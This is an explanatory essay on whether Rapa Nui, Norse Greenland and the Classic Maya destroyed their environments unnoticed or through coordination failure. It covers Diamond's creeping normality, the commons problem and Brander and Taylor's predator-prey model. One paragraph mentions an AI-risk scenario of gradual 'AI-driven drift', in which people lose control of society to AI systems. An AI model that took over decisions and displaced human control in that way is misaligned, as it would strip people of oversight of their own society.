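# Creeping normality, societal collapse and the Easter Island dispute

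## The three societies and the terms of the dispute

Archaeologists and historians disagree about whether some past societies destroyed the forests and soils they lived on and, if they did, why nobody stopped in time. The best-known case is Rapa Nui, the Pacific island also called Easter Island. Polynesian settlers found a palm forest there, and a few centuries later hardly any palms were left. In *Easter's End*, a Discover magazine essay, the geographer Jared Diamond (1995) asked what the islanders were thinking "when they cut down the last palm tree". One answer he later gave was creeping normality, which means that people accept a large change because it comes in steps too small to notice.

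Diamond extended the argument to Norse Greenland, the Classic Maya and several other societies in *Collapse* (2005, revised 2011). The archaeologist Joseph Tainter had dismissed this kind of explanation in 1988 because he could not believe that a complex society would "sit by and watch" as it grew weaker. Diamond quotes that remark in his overview of *Collapse* (Penguin, 2005) and answers that people have often done this. Specialists agree on much of the chronology behind the argument but less on what "collapse" should mean, which is one source of the dispute.

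### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, home of the Rapanui people, is a volcanic island of about 164 square kilometres in the south-eastern Pacific. Chile, which governs it, lies some 3,700 kilometres to the east, and the nearest inhabited land, Pitcairn Island, is roughly 2,000 kilometres to the west. Marshall points out in *What really happened on Easter Island?*, an August 2026 overview in Scientific American, that the island gets less rain than most of Polynesia and that the rain is erratic. The island also lacked the big hardwood trees from which Polynesians built ocean-going canoes. Carl Lipo, an archaeologist at Binghamton University, told Marshall that the local palms, "big, floppy things", were no substitute. A family that ran short of food in 1600 probably could not sail away. That isolation is one reason Diamond picked the island, since no neighbour could have caused a decline there before Europeans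 came.

Most specialists date permanent settlement to around 1200 to 1250. Lipo and Terry Hunt found no evidence of anyone on the island before about 1200, according to the University of Hawaii at Manoa's *Evidence suggests colonization of Rapa Nui took place later than previously assumed*. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues, 2021) gives the twelfth to thirteenth century, and *Megalithic statue (moai) production on Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)* (Lipo, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) gives the thirteenth. Hunt and Lipo co-authored both papers, so these estimates are not independent. But *Human Settlement and Landscape Anthropization of Remote Oceanic Islands* (Rull, 2023) also accepts abundant, well-dated evidence for permanent settlement from 1200 to 1300, although Rull disagrees with Hunt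 and Lipo about much else.

Rull nevertheless thinks, along with a minority of researchers, that people reached the island earlier. Pollen of *Verbena litoralis*, an American weed of farmed and disturbed ground that spreads with people, appears in the sediment of the crater lake Rano Raraku from about 450 BCE, together with the first signs of fire and a retreat of the forest. Other researchers have proposed a light occupation from about 800 CE. Nobody has found a house, tool or grave from these supposed early settlers, and Rull has to assume that later activity or a rising sea removed the traces.

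The settlement date determines how long the forest took to disappear. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2020) begins its population reconstruction at 890 CE, and Rull dates full deforestation to 1600. That is about 24 generations of thirty years, compared with about 13 if settlement began in 1200. A slower loss makes it more plausible that no one noticed it. Hunt also argues that if people settled late and began clearing the forest within a century of landing, the island never had an early period of harmony from which to decline.

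None of these authors disputes that the island lost its forest. DiNapoli and colleagues describe an extensive palm forest that had largely disappeared by 1722, because people cleared it for farmland and because of the Pacific rat, which came with the settlers. No native palm woodland remains today, and grass covers about three-quarters of the island.

Between the thirteenth and seventeenth centuries the Rapanui also carved more than 1,000 stone statues, called *moai*, and stood many of them on stone platforms, called *ahu*. Over 95 per cent of the statues came from a single quarry at Rano Raraku. Early ethnographers described a society of clans with their own territories and leaders. Lipo and colleagues photographed the quarry from drones and counted 30 separate working areas. They see no sign that a single authority was in charge.

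The Dutch captain Jacob Roggeveen sighted the island on 5 April 1722, Easter Sunday. A few days later he led a party ashore. His sailors shot dead ten to twelve Rapanui, and the ships left that evening. "Pre-contact" means before this visit. Dutch and Spanish visitors in 1722 and 1770 estimated the population at no more than a few thousand. To Europeans, that seemed too few people, on too poor an island, to have made so many statues. DiNapoli and colleagues argue that much of the collapse story grew out of this apparent mismatch. If so, the story began as an inference about who must once have lived there, made before anyone had the means to test it.

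### Norse Greenland and the Classic Maya

Norse settlers, mostly from Iceland, founded two colonies in south-western Greenland around 985. The larger, the Eastern Settlement, was towards the southern tip, and the Western Settlement was several hundred kilometres further up the coast. Both kept cattle and sheep near the limit of where this is possible, with a short summer to grow hay for a long winter. The bishop's farm at Gardar had a barn for about 165 cows. Around 1360 visitors from the Eastern Settlement found the Western Settlement empty, though hundreds of people had once lived there. By the mid-1400s the Eastern Settlement was gone too, while the Inuit, who hunted along the same coasts, remained. Diamond writes that the Norse starved, died in fighting or emigrated, but he does not claim to know in what proportions.

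Many of the greatest Classic Maya cities were in the southern lowlands, in what is now northern Guatemala, Belize and the neighbouring parts of Mexico. People left most of these cities between about 750 and 950, some much earlier than others, and rulers stopped putting up dated monuments. City life continued further north, in Yucatán, and several million people speak Mayan languages today, so the Maya did not disappear. Diamond confines his case to the south. This still leaves him with a puzzle, because he puts the former population of the southern cities in the millions but knows of no sign that large numbers of newcomers arrived in the northern ones.

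### What counts as a collapse

Diamond defines collapse as "a drastic decrease in human population size and/or political/economic/social complexity" that covers a considerable area and lasts for a long time. Because of the "and/or", a society can collapse even if few people die, provided that its government, trade and crafts break down.

He does not count as collapse ordinary ups and downs, the replacement of one elite by another, or a conquest that leaves the region as a whole as populous and complex as before. He also rejects a definition that requires everybody to die, because it would exclude most of the cases that people call collapses. He admits that the exact line is arbitrary. In his overview of the Penguin edition, he gives the Irish famine of 1846 to 1851 as an example of a population decline too temporary to qualify. This is an odd choice, since the island of Ireland still has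 fewer inhabitants than it had before the famine. In OER Project's short teaching film *Collapse*, he speaks of population or standard of living and does not mention complexity.

In *A People's History of Collapse*, the introduction to his Penguin book *Goliath's Curse*, Luke Kemp instead defines collapse as the breakdown of structures of power, by which he means control over decisions, resources, violence and information. By this definition, a Maya royal court could collapse while the farmers who had fed it survived and were perhaps no worse off.

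So the same facts can support different verdicts. Royal government certainly ended in the southern Maya cities, but it is unclear how many people died and how many left. The Norse disappeared from Greenland altogether, but if most of them sailed to Iceland or Norway, their departure was a fairly sensible retreat.

The ambiguity matters most for Rapa Nui. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), based on the remains of 15 people, rejects a severe population crash during the 1600s. That result concerns deaths and does not establish whether the clans gave up an older political or religious order at the time, which might still count as collapse under Diamond's definition. Lima and colleagues apply the word "collapse" to declines that lasted a few generations, a looser use than most readers of Diamond would expect.

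Diamond concedes that even for the best-studied cases no one knows what the last phase was like. People may have starved en masse or resettled elsewhere, or deaths may have only slightly exceeded births. For example, a community of 2,000 that shrinks by half a per cent a year loses ten people in the first year, nearly 800 in the first century and almost two-thirds of its population within two centuries. Historians would call the result a collapse, although the people living through it might not have seen any single year as a disaster.

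### Ecocide, carrying capacity, overshoot and shifting baselines

In this literature, ecocide means that a society destroyed itself by destroying its own environment. Diamond calls it "unintended ecological suicide", so the word does not imply malice here, unlike the crime of the same name that some lawyers want to add to international law. In the typical course he describes, the population grows, farmers work their land harder and expand onto poorer land, and the soil or woodland deteriorates. They then have to abandon the poorer land with more people to feed than before, and hunger, war and revolt follow. This sequence does not show whether people understood what they were doing.

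The carrying capacity of a place is the largest population that it can feed indefinitely with a given way of farming and fishing. Overshoot is growth beyond that number. Lima and colleagues work with a standard equation that ties the two together:

N(next) = N × exp(r × (1 − N/K))

Here N is the current population, r its maximum growth rate, and K the carrying capacity. The population grows when N is below K and shrinks when N is above K. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 people live on an island that can feed exactly 3,000, that r is 0.5 per thirty-year generation, and that K then drops to 2,000. About 2,340 people are left after one generation and about 2,150 after two. These islanders are living beyond their means, even though their numbers never rose, because the carrying capacity fell.

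The main disagreement about Rapa Nui is over what changed the island's carrying capacity (K). Lima and colleagues let K vary with climate and palm cover, and they treat palm cover as a stand-in for farmland and yields, so fewer palms mean less food. DiNapoli and colleagues argue that palms had never been an important food, that clearing them opened ground for crops, and that rock gardens (plots with stones laid on or mixed into the soil) then made that ground more productive. On this account, K may have risen as the palms were cleared. Both teams can therefore accept the same decline in palm pollen and still disagree about whether the loss of palms caused hunger.

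A shifting baseline is a reference point that moves because each generation takes the state it first knew as normal. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the problem in a short 1995 paper about his own profession. He observed that experts tended to judge a fish stock against its size at the start of their careers, when it might already have been badly depleted, and that their successors then did the same with a smaller stock. If the stock falls by 20 per cent in each of five generations, only about a third of the fish remain at the end, though no generation has witnessed a larger fall than that. Good records can keep the baseline fixed, and most modern stock assessments do take historical catches into account. Old anecdotes are less reliable, since they may exaggerate how plentiful the fish once were.

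### The rival explanations

There are three competing explanations. The first is that people did not notice the decline because each year's loss was too small or too irregular, and because creeping normality and landscape amnesia (forgetting how different the surroundings looked decades ago) kept them from seeing the trend. The second is a coordination failure, in which people saw the decline, but each family or clan gained by carrying on and no agreement bound them all to stop. The third is that the cause came from outside, on Rapa Nui chiefly through slave raids and epidemics after 1722, and that later writers misread the evidence as self-destruction.

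The first two explanations can both be true. Diamond lists both among the reasons any people may overuse the resources it depends on, since normal fluctuations mask the early signs of depletion and people struggle to agree on restraint. The third challenges him more directly, at least on Rapa Nui. If the population never crashed before 1722, there was no self-inflicted crash for unnoticed depletion or bad incentives to explain. For Greenland and the Maya, climate is the most commonly proposed outside cause, and it can work alongside human mistakes.

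The answer matters to writers on AI risk because some of them expect AI-driven drift, in which people gradually lose control over society as AI systems take over work and decisions, with no single event to raise the alarm. If past societies failed because they did not notice what was happening, better measurement and longer records might have helped them. If they noticed but could not agree, they would have needed a way to hold one another to a common decision.

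## The view that the decline went unnoticed

### Flenley and Bahn's ecological catastrophe

Others blamed the Rapanui for the loss of the island's forest long before Diamond did. The French navigator La Pérouse, who visited in 1786, wrote that the inhabitants had imprudently cut down their trees long ago. During a long stay on Mauritius, he had learned that trees on a windswept island do not grow back unless something shelters them from the sea. In the 1970s the American anthropologist William Mulloy began to present Rapa Nui as a warning to the whole planet. Flenley and Bahn, in *Conflicting Views of Easter Island* (2007), credit both men as forerunners.

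John Flenley, a geographer and botanist, supplied the botanical evidence. In studies from 1984 onwards, he and Sarah King drilled columns of sediment from the island's crater swamps and identified the pollen in each layer. They found that a subtropical forest with a giant palm had covered the island for at least 30,000 years before people came. Flenley and the archaeologist Paul Bahn then argued in *Easter Island, Earth Island* (1992) that the islanders must have caused an ecological catastrophe, since a heavily forested island had become barren. They blame deforestation, population growth, soil erosion, rats, and the overuse of birds and shellfish. They accept that drought or cooling may have played a part, but point out that the island's vegetation had survived much larger climate changes during the Ice Age.

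They also remark that Diamond drew much of his Rapa Nui section from their books, so it is hardly surprising that they agree with him. Their agreement therefore adds little independent support. They concede that they have not proved that a disaster took place, only that it could well have happened and probably did. A pedestrian who sees a car speeding towards him, they add, does not wait for certainty before he jumps. That may be a good reason for caution today, but it is no evidence about the seventeenth century. The linguist Jacques Guy made a related complaint about the 2003 revision of their book in a hostile review, Times Higher Education's *El Gigante is a huge letdown on return trip* (2004). He thought that the book asked readers to take too much on faith. (Guy also had a quarrel of his own with the book over the island's script.)

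Flenley and Bahn's thesis about what happened to the island does not settle what the islanders knew. Flenley seems to disagree on that point with the account that Diamond built on his work. According to *Global Lessons from Easter Island*, an article in the New Zealand science magazine NZSM, Flenley believes that the islanders knew they had reached their last tree and cut it down anyway.

### Four ways to fail

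Diamond's own contribution was to ask why nobody stopped. Students in his course on collapses at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to know what the islander had said while cutting down the last palm. Diamond (2003) sorted the possible answers into four groups in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, a lecture published by the website Edge. The groups became the framework of chapter 14 of *Collapse*, where he admits that the boundaries between them are fuzzy.

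A society may fail to anticipate a problem because it has no experience of anything similar, like the British colonists who released rabbits and foxes in Australia. It may also have had such experience but forgotten it. The Maya, Diamond writes, had been through a severe drought centuries before the one that struck them in the ninth century, but their inscriptions recorded the deeds of kings and the movements of the planets, not the weather. Or it may reason from a false analogy. The Norse who settled Iceland saw the same kinds of trees as at home and assumed that the soil was just as heavy. But it was light volcanic ash, and much of it blew away once they had cleared the trees.

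A society may also fail to perceive a problem that has already arrived. Some problems are invisible, such as the exhaustion of soil nutrients, which nobody could measure before modern chemistry. Sometimes the people in charge live too far away to see the problem. Perhaps most often, Diamond thinks, the problem is a slow trend hidden by large ups and downs. He puts creeping normality and landscape amnesia in this last category.

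People who notice a problem may still not try to solve it, because some of them profit from it, a solution would conflict with values they hold dear, or they cannot bear to think about it. Those who try may fail because the remedy is too expensive, comes too late or makes matters worse. For example, Australians imported the cane toad to control insect pests, but it became a pest itself.

This scheme gives Diamond a better answer to Tainter than simply saying that societies have often failed to act. Tainter had argued that rulers would surely act once a resource's deterioration became "apparent" to them. If it never becomes apparent, rulers can be as competent as Tainter supposes and still do nothing. But Diamond writes that the most frequent of the four failures is the failure even to try, rather than the failure to perceive, and he gives failure to try by far the most space.

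### Creeping normality and landscape amnesia

Diamond's term is "creeping normalcy", which he says he took from politicians. If schools, traffic or the economy get slightly worse in an average year, but some years are better than the one before, nobody can identify the year in which things went wrong. Meanwhile, people's sense of what is normal shifts, and it may take decades before they suddenly realise how much better things used to be.

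Diamond illustrates landscape amnesia with an example from his own life. As a teenager he spent the summers of 1953 and 1956 in Montana's Big Hole Basin, when snow lay on the surrounding mountaintops even in midsummer. When he next returned, 42 years later in 1998, the snow had almost gone, and in 2001 and 2003 it melted altogether. Friends who lived there were less aware of the change than he was, because they compared each summer with the previous few.

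The anecdote illustrates the difference between two effects that Diamond tends to conflate: year-to-year variation, which can hide a trend even from someone with a perfect memory, and a shifting baseline, which can hide even a perfectly smooth decline. Diamond noticed the missing snow because his long absence had preserved his baseline. Rapa Nui had few if any returning visitors of this kind, so its isolation, which Diamond mostly treats as the reason nobody could escape, would also have made the change harder to see.

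One man's recollection of two summers is weak evidence for a claim about whole societies. His friends were also only "less aware" of the change, which does not mean they failed to notice it.

### How long noise can hide a trend

Diamond's main example of a hidden trend is global warming. He imagines a climate that warms by 0.01 degrees a year on average, while one summer is three degrees warmer than the last and another four degrees cooler. He does not calculate how long the trend would stay hidden.

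Let b be the yearly trend and s the typical scatter of individual years around it, and assume that one year's scatter is unrelated to the next. Someone who fits a straight line to n yearly readings obtains a slope with a standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate) of roughly

SE = s × √(12 / n³)

A common rule of thumb is to take a slope seriously once it is at least twice its standard error. Setting b equal to 2 × SE and rearranging gives

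n³ = 48 × s² / b²

With a trend of 0.01 degrees a year and a scatter of 1 degree, n³ is 480,000 and n is about 78 years. The warming by then is less than 0.8 degrees, which is smaller than the typical difference between one year and the next. Even after 78 years, the observer has only an even chance of detecting the trend, because the fitted slope falls below the true one about half the time. Reaching a four-in-five chance takes about 99 years. The swings in Diamond's example are larger and imply a scatter of about 2.3 degrees, which increases the time needed for an even chance from 78 years to about 138.

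This assumes that someone keeps written readings and that successors continue the series in the same way. The trend is much harder to detect from memory. Over 40 years it adds up to 0.4 degrees, which is less than its own standard error, so even a farmer who remembered every summer accurately would have no good reason to believe in it. Medieval Greenlanders had no thermometers and plausibly would have missed a trend this slow.

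However, the result depends heavily on the rate of change. In the 2003 lecture, Diamond gave the warming as 0.17 degrees a year, probably a slip for 0.17 degrees a decade. If the climate had warmed that much each year, with a scatter of 1 degree, 12 years of readings would have been enough to detect the trend.

Forests also behave differently from temperatures. A cold summer can follow a warm one, but a felled palm takes many years to replace. Suppose that an island loses its forest evenly over 300 years, a third of one per cent of the original cover each year. Noise alone could keep that trend below the threshold for 50 years only if the islanders' yearly impressions of their forest were wrong by about 17 per cent of the original cover, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Errors that large seem unlikely on a small island. Noise is therefore a plausible reason why people might miss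 a change in climate, but a weak one for the loss of palms, which Diamond needs the shifting baseline to explain.

### The last palm

He first set out the argument in the 1995 Discover essay, which also circulates under the title *Easter Island's End*. It reappears in *Collapse* ten years later with few changes, apart from the age of his sons, whom he uses as an example of children who cannot picture the past. Diamond begins by rejecting the scene that his students had in mind. They imagined a tall forest one year and a single tree the next, which some fool then cuts down. He thinks that the loss went more like this:

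1. In any one year people clear a few trees in one place, while saplings come up on an abandoned garden somewhere else. The forest looks much the same as it did the year before.
2. Only the oldest islanders can compare the present with the forest of their childhood. They are few, and the young cannot really imagine what they describe.
3. Over the generations the trees become fewer and smaller, and people depend on them less.
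4. Someone eventually cuts the last adult palm that bears fruit. By then palms have long ceased to matter to the economy, so nobody treats this as an important event.
5. Only saplings remain, and people clear them along with the bushes. Nobody notices when the last one falls.

On this view, there was no single moment when the islanders foolishly chose to destroy their forest. By the time only one palm was left, it was a small plant of no obvious use, and saving it would not have brought back the forest. The decisions that mattered came generations earlier, when palms were still plentiful and felling one did no visible harm.

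Diamond strengthens this argument with a comparison of Pacific islands, which suggests that the Rapanui need not have been any more reckless than their neighbours. He and Barry Rolett used early European journals to estimate how far Pacific Islanders had deforested 81 islands before Europeans altered them, then compared the results with nine physical features of each island. Dry, cool, low, small and remote islands had lost the most forest, as had those that received little volcanic ash or Asian dust to renew the soil. Rapa Nui had almost all of these disadvantages, and the statistical model placed it among the three islands where deforestation should be worst. A rate of felling that a warm, wet island could replace each year might therefore have led to a steady loss on Rapa Nui. Settlers who had learned about forests on islands where trees grew back faster could easily have misjudged this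 one, much as the Norse misjudged Iceland. The comparison can show that the forest was easy to destroy, but not whether anyone noticed it disappearing.

One common reply is that the island is too small for the decline to have gone unnoticed. The Bradshaw Foundation's *Sentinels in Stone Fall of Easter Island's Culture* notes that a person on the highest summit can see the whole island, and concludes that whoever felled the last tree must have known it was the last. This objection is weaker than it appears, because an islander on the summit could see how many trees were standing that day, but not how many had stood there in her great-grandmother's time. A knee-high palm among bushes would also be hard to pick out from that height.

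Diamond's own account of the island's food also makes it hard to believe that the decline went unnoticed. In his 1995 essay, he reports that porpoises supplied nearly a third of the bones in the early rubbish heaps, and that their bones disappear "abruptly" around 1500 because the islanders no longer had trees from which to build seagoing canoes. A family that could no longer get porpoise would surely have noticed, whether or not it had kept track of the trees. The islanders might not have known that the loss of trees was the cause, but that is different from not noticing the change. The claim that palms had become unimportant by the end has a similar problem. Diamond also holds that the loss of tree cover exposed the soil to sun, wind and rain and so reduced the harvests. If he is right, people still depended on the forest after they had stopped using palm trunks.

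### What the view predicts, and where it is conjecture

If the islanders failed to notice, the forest must have disappeared slowly compared with a human lifetime. Diamond accepts this, writing that the shoguns of early Tokugawa Japan recognised deforestation more easily because it spread so fast. Rapid forest loss on Rapa Nui would therefore count against his view.

Diamond is vague about how fast the forest disappeared. In his 1995 essay, he writes that settlers arrived around 400 and the palm died out soon after 1400, a thousand years later, but also that the forest vanished "slowly, over decades". The difference matters because old people can remember changes that took decades. In *Collapse*, he writes that the last sapling fell centuries after the valuable forest had gone. Most specialists now accept a later settlement date. If that date is right and the palm died out soon after 1400,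 it survived people's arrival by only six or seven generations, which leaves less time for islanders to forget the forest than Diamond's original dates did.

The view also implies that people gradually switched from palms to smaller trees and other fuels before the palms ran out. There should be no signs of alarm, such as protected groves or rationed timber, from when the forest was still extensive. But an absence of such measures would be just as likely if the islanders had seen the danger and failed to agree on a response. Evidence that they did protect trees would be more informative, because it would show that some of them had noticed the decline.

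Written records should also help, though Diamond does not claim they are enough. He observes that Americans bought smaller cars for a year or two after the 1973 oil crisis, then went back to large ones despite everything journalists and scholars had written about the crisis.

Pollen and bones show that the trees and animals disappeared, but not what anyone thought about it, and Diamond does not claim otherwise. He introduces the argument with "I suspect" in 1995 and again in 2005, and in *Collapse* he offers landscape amnesia only as "part of the answer". Much of the rest is in the conditional, as when he writes that the yearly changes "would have been" almost undetectable and that no one "would have noticed" the last sapling. He cites no Rapanui tradition about a forgotten forest. His support for the claim that people overlook gradual change comes from Montana, Los Angeles and his sons.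 The argument is a reasonable guess about how people behave, and it shows that the islanders could have lost their forest without being stupid, but it does not establish that they lost it this way.

### Which collapses Diamond explains by failed perception

In chapter 14, creeping normality is one of several explanations Diamond gives for collapse, though readers often take it to be his general theory. He assigns every major case to more than one group. The table shows where he places the four ancient societies most important to the argument. The Anasazi were farmers in what is now the south-western United States, with a major centre at Chaco Canyon.

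| Society | Did not anticipate | Did not perceive | Did not try | Tried and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapa Nui | – | Gradual loss of the forest | Chiefs competed to put up statues; religion required timber for them | – |
| Norse Greenland | The European market for walrus ivory would collapse; sea ice would obstruct shipping | Gradual cooling | Chiefs pursued their own interests; people clung to Christian and European ways | Cold and unreliable resources defeated almost everyone who settled there |
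| Classic Maya | Drought would return; clearing the hills at Copán would erode the soil | Gradual drying | Kings competed to put up monuments | – |
| Anasazi | Drought would return | Gradual drying | – | The region defeated many other farming societies |

The entries for failed perception in Greenland, the Maya lowlands and the American Southwest all come from one sentence. Diamond writes there that the Greenlanders had difficulty recognising that their climate was growing colder, and that the Maya and Anasazi had trouble telling that theirs was growing drier. He offers no evidence at that point about what any of them noticed. A shorter version in the 2003 lecture leaves out the Anasazi and also includes no evidence.

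The sentence is also about climate. Diamond does not suggest there that the Norse overlooked the erosion of their pastures or that the Maya overlooked the loss of their forests, although he counts environmental damage among the causes of both collapses. He therefore extends the Rapa Nui argument to the other cases less fully than it first appears. The people of Rapa Nui supposedly missed a change they were causing themselves, while the other societies supposedly missed a change in climate that they did not cause. A Norse farmer who had noticed the cooling could not have stopped it, though he might have kept fewer cows or hunted more seals.

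When Diamond explains at length why these societies did not change course, he cites interests and values. He writes that the Greenland Norse were in effect prepared to die as Christian farmers rather than live as Inuit. A Maya king who built smaller monuments to spare the forest would have lost the respect his position depended on.

Diamond's verdict on Rapa Nui varies. In the 2003 lecture he remarks, partly in his students' voice, that the islanders "must have realized" what destroying their forest would do to them. In *Cocooned by privilege but driving on the edge*, a later article about why he wrote *Collapse*, he states the opposite, that they had no way of knowing the consequences. He could reconcile this later view with the last-palm argument, but it is a different claim, because people can watch a forest disappear without foreseeing what will follow.

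Diamond's 1995 essay already contains both explanations. Just before he describes how hard the yearly changes would have been to detect, he writes that carvers, officials and chiefs would have overruled any islander who warned about deforestation, which assumes that somebody might have noticed it. In *Twilight at Easter*, a 2004 essay for The New York Review of Books, he says that all four kinds of failure probably contributed on Rapa Nui, but that conflicts of interest may have been the most important, since a chief who refused to cut trees for statues would soon have been "out of a job".

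## The view that people saw the decline and could not stop it

Diamond's chief may see that the forest is shrinking and still have good reason to cut down more of it. This is a coordination failure, so accurate records alone would not solve it.

### Why each clan keeps felling

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its usual name, the tragedy of the commons, in 1968. His example was a shared pasture, where each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra animal while all the herders share the damage to the grass.

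The same reasoning applies to palms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten clans share a forest. A clan that fells a palm gains 10 baskets of food from the ground it has cleared. The island eventually loses 30 baskets through poorer soil and fewer seedlings, and the ten clans share this loss equally, at 3 baskets each. The table shows what one clan gains or loses.

| | The other nine clans spare their palms | The other nine clans fell one palm each |
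|---|---|---|
| This clan spares its palm | 0 | −27 |
| This clan fells one palm | +7 | −20 |

Each clan is 7 baskets better off felling trees than holding back, whatever the others do. So all ten fell trees and lose 20 baskets each, though they would have lost nothing if all had held back. This would happen even if every clan knew these figures. A fine of more than 7 baskets would change the result, if the clans could agree on one and collect it.

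The argument depends on the forest being shared. If a clan owned its palms, it would bear the whole loss of 30 baskets from felling one and end up 20 baskets worse off, so it would leave the palm standing. The Rapanui clans had separate territories, which weakens the argument, although some of the damage may have crossed boundaries. The argument also requires a standing palm to be worth more to the island than the garden that replaces it. If the total loss were only 5 baskets, felling would benefit everyone and there would be no tragedy.

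### Rivalry over statues

Competition for prestige could have given clans more reason to fell palms. If a bigger statue requires a palm, and outranking its neighbours is worth another 4 baskets to a clan, the advantage of felling rises from 7 baskets to 11. Once every clan has built a bigger statue, the palms are gone and no clan has gained rank.

The evidence that rivalry over statues destroyed the palms is weak, because it is doubtful that the statues used up many of them. DiNapoli, Lipo and Hunt (2021), in *Triumph of the Commons*, argue from the archaeological record and from experiments that the Rapanui moved the statues without trees, and that palm wood was too soft to carry the weight. They also cite radiocarbon dates which show that work at the Rano Raraku quarry continued long after most of the palms had disappeared. Lipo and Hunt are the best-known advocates of the idea that the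 statues "walked" upright, so they are not neutral on this point. Rivalry may still have led to some tree loss indirectly, since carvers and hauliers had to eat and their food came partly from cleared land, but how much extra clearing this required is guesswork.

### Brander and Taylor's model

The economists Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, turned the commons argument into a model of the island's whole history. They adapted the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, with people as the predator and the island's forest and soil, treated as a single stock, as the prey. Anyone may use this stock freely. Two equations describe how it and the population change:

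dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − abLS

dL/dt = L(n + f × abS)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Stock of forest and soil | 12,000 at the start |
| L | Number of people | 40 at the start |
| K | Largest stock the island can hold | 12,000 |
| r | Growth rate of the stock when it is far below K | 0.04 |
| a | Harvest per unit of labour, per unit of stock | 0.00001 |
| b | Share of labour spent on harvesting | 0.4 |
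| n | Net growth rate of the population without the resource | −0.1 |
| f | Strength with which food per head raises population growth | 4 |

All rates are per decade. Brander and Taylor use α, β and φ for a, b and f. K is a limit on the forest and soil here, but in the population equation that Lima and colleagues use, it is a limit on people.

The first equation is regrowth minus harvest. Regrowth is slow when the stock is very small, because little is left to reproduce, and when it is nearly full, because there is no room. Each person harvests abS, so the same work brings in less food as the forest thins. In the second equation, the population would shrink by 10 per cent a decade if there were nothing to harvest, and more food per head raises the growth rate.

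People spend the other 60 per cent of their labour on tools, houses and statues, which use up none of the stock. The model can therefore produce a collapse without rivalry over statues. If its islanders cared more about statues and less about food, they would harvest less.

In the steady state neither quantity changes. The population is constant when n + f × abS is zero, so

S* = −n / (f × ab) = 0.1 / (4 × 0.00001 × 0.4) = 6,250

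The stock is constant when regrowth equals harvest, which gives

L* = (r / ab) × (1 − S*/K) = 10,000 × (1 − 6,250/12,000) ≈ 4,792

On these figures the island could support about 4,800 people indefinitely, with roughly half of its original stock remaining. Brander and Taylor's simulation starts with 40 settlers in about 400 CE, who have little effect on the forest for 300 years. The population then grows quickly and reaches about 10,000, more than twice the sustainable number, some 900 years after settlement. The stock continues to fall until close to 1500. By 1722 about 3,800 people remain, not far from the 3,000 that Brander and Taylor use as the estimate for that year.

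"Collapse" is a strong word for this decline. With the published values, the equations give a population that never shrinks by more than about 2.6 per cent in a decade. The stock, S, never falls below about 4,600, nearly two-fifths of what the settlers found. The real palm forest disappeared almost completely, so S cannot be read as a count of palms.

### Why a slow-growing palm leads to boom and bust

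When the population peaks, the stock has fallen to its steady-state level of 6,250, which yields just enough food per head for births to match deaths. But 10,000 people harvest 250 units a decade and only 120 grow back, so the stock keeps falling. Food per head then drops below the replacement level, and the population declines until the forest can recover. Population and forest would eventually spiral in towards the steady state if nothing else intervened.

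Brander and Taylor think Rapa Nui was unusual in having a slow-growing palm. They identify it as the Chilean wine palm, which takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit even in good conditions. The coconut and the Fiji fan palm, which are common elsewhere in Polynesia, take seven to ten. To represent an island with those palms, they raise the forest's growth rate, r, from 0.04 to 0.35 and change nothing else. The population then peaks at 42,245 and settles at 41,927, a fall of less than 1 per cent. Because the forest replaces most of what people take, the stock declines only as the population grows, and births slow well before the limit. With the other values unchanged, the cycles disappear completely once r exceeds 0.71.

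The same equations could explain why the people who settled the dozen Polynesian "mystery islands" left or died out before Europeans came. If K is below the 6,250 units needed to keep births level with deaths, the population has no steady state above zero. All but one of these islands are small.

The model's ability to cover all these cases is a point in its favour, but it is not a test of what happened on Rapa Nui. Brander and Taylor chose values that would roughly reproduce the island's past as specialists understood it in the 1990s, and they admit that their conversion of fruiting age into a growth rate is "very rough". The timing also depends on settlement around 400. If the same simulation starts in 1200, the population in 1722 is only about 3,700 and still rising, and nearly nine-tenths of the stock is intact. To fit the later settlement date that most specialists now accept, people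 in the model must multiply or clear land much faster than Brander and Taylor assumed.

### What the people in the model know

People in this model see the current state of the forest correctly. The harvest depends on S, the true current stock, and food becomes more expensive as the stock shrinks because it takes more work to get. No one compares the forest with an outdated baseline or mistakes a trend for a run of bad years. The boom and bust still happens, so a collapse by itself isn't evidence that people failed to see the decline.

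They do ignore the future, so Merico (2017) classes them as "myopic" in *Models of Easter Island Human-Resource Dynamics*, a review of some 30 articles. But short-sightedness is only one possible reason for such behaviour. If anyone may fell any tree, even a far-sighted family has little reason to spare one, because somebody else will probably take it.

Brander and Taylor do not claim that the real islanders understood their situation. They think individuals may never have recognised the depletion, since the forest would have shrunk by no more than 5 per cent over a typical adult life of about 30 years. That figure is correct as a share of the original stock, but the fastest loss in their simulation is nearly 7 per cent of the remaining stock in 30 years. Merico doubts that a people who planned and carried out such large projects would have failed to notice the change, and he points to later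 research suggesting that about 40 per cent of the Rapanui lived to between 40 and 55.

The palm grew so slowly that someone who planted a seedling would probably have died, or at least stopped working, before it bore fruit. Neither explanation quite covers this further difficulty. Even if all the living clans had understood the problem and trusted one another, replanting would have meant working for the benefit of people not yet born.

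### Could better institutions have prevented it?

Several economists have added rules and property ownership to the model. Coats and Dalton (2000), in *Could institutional reform have saved Easter Island?*, simulated markets and different kinds of property rights, and concluded that changes to the island's economic institutions could have reduced the swings between feast and famine. This fits the palm example, since an owner bears the loss that a clan in a shared forest passes on to others.

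Taylor, in *Environmental crises past present and future*, returned to the 1998 model and added both limits on overharvesting and a tipping point, a threshold that separates recovery from ruin. On one side of it the island settles into a steady state, and on the other both people and resource die out. The original equations exclude that outcome for Rapa Nui, because with the published values they always lead back to 4,792 people. Wolcott and Conrad (2011), in *Agroecology of an Island Economy*, object to this feature. They consider a model that spirals towards a steady state inappropriate for an island whose population peaked and then went into permanent decline. (Whether Rapa Nui's did so before Europeans arrived is itself in dispute.)

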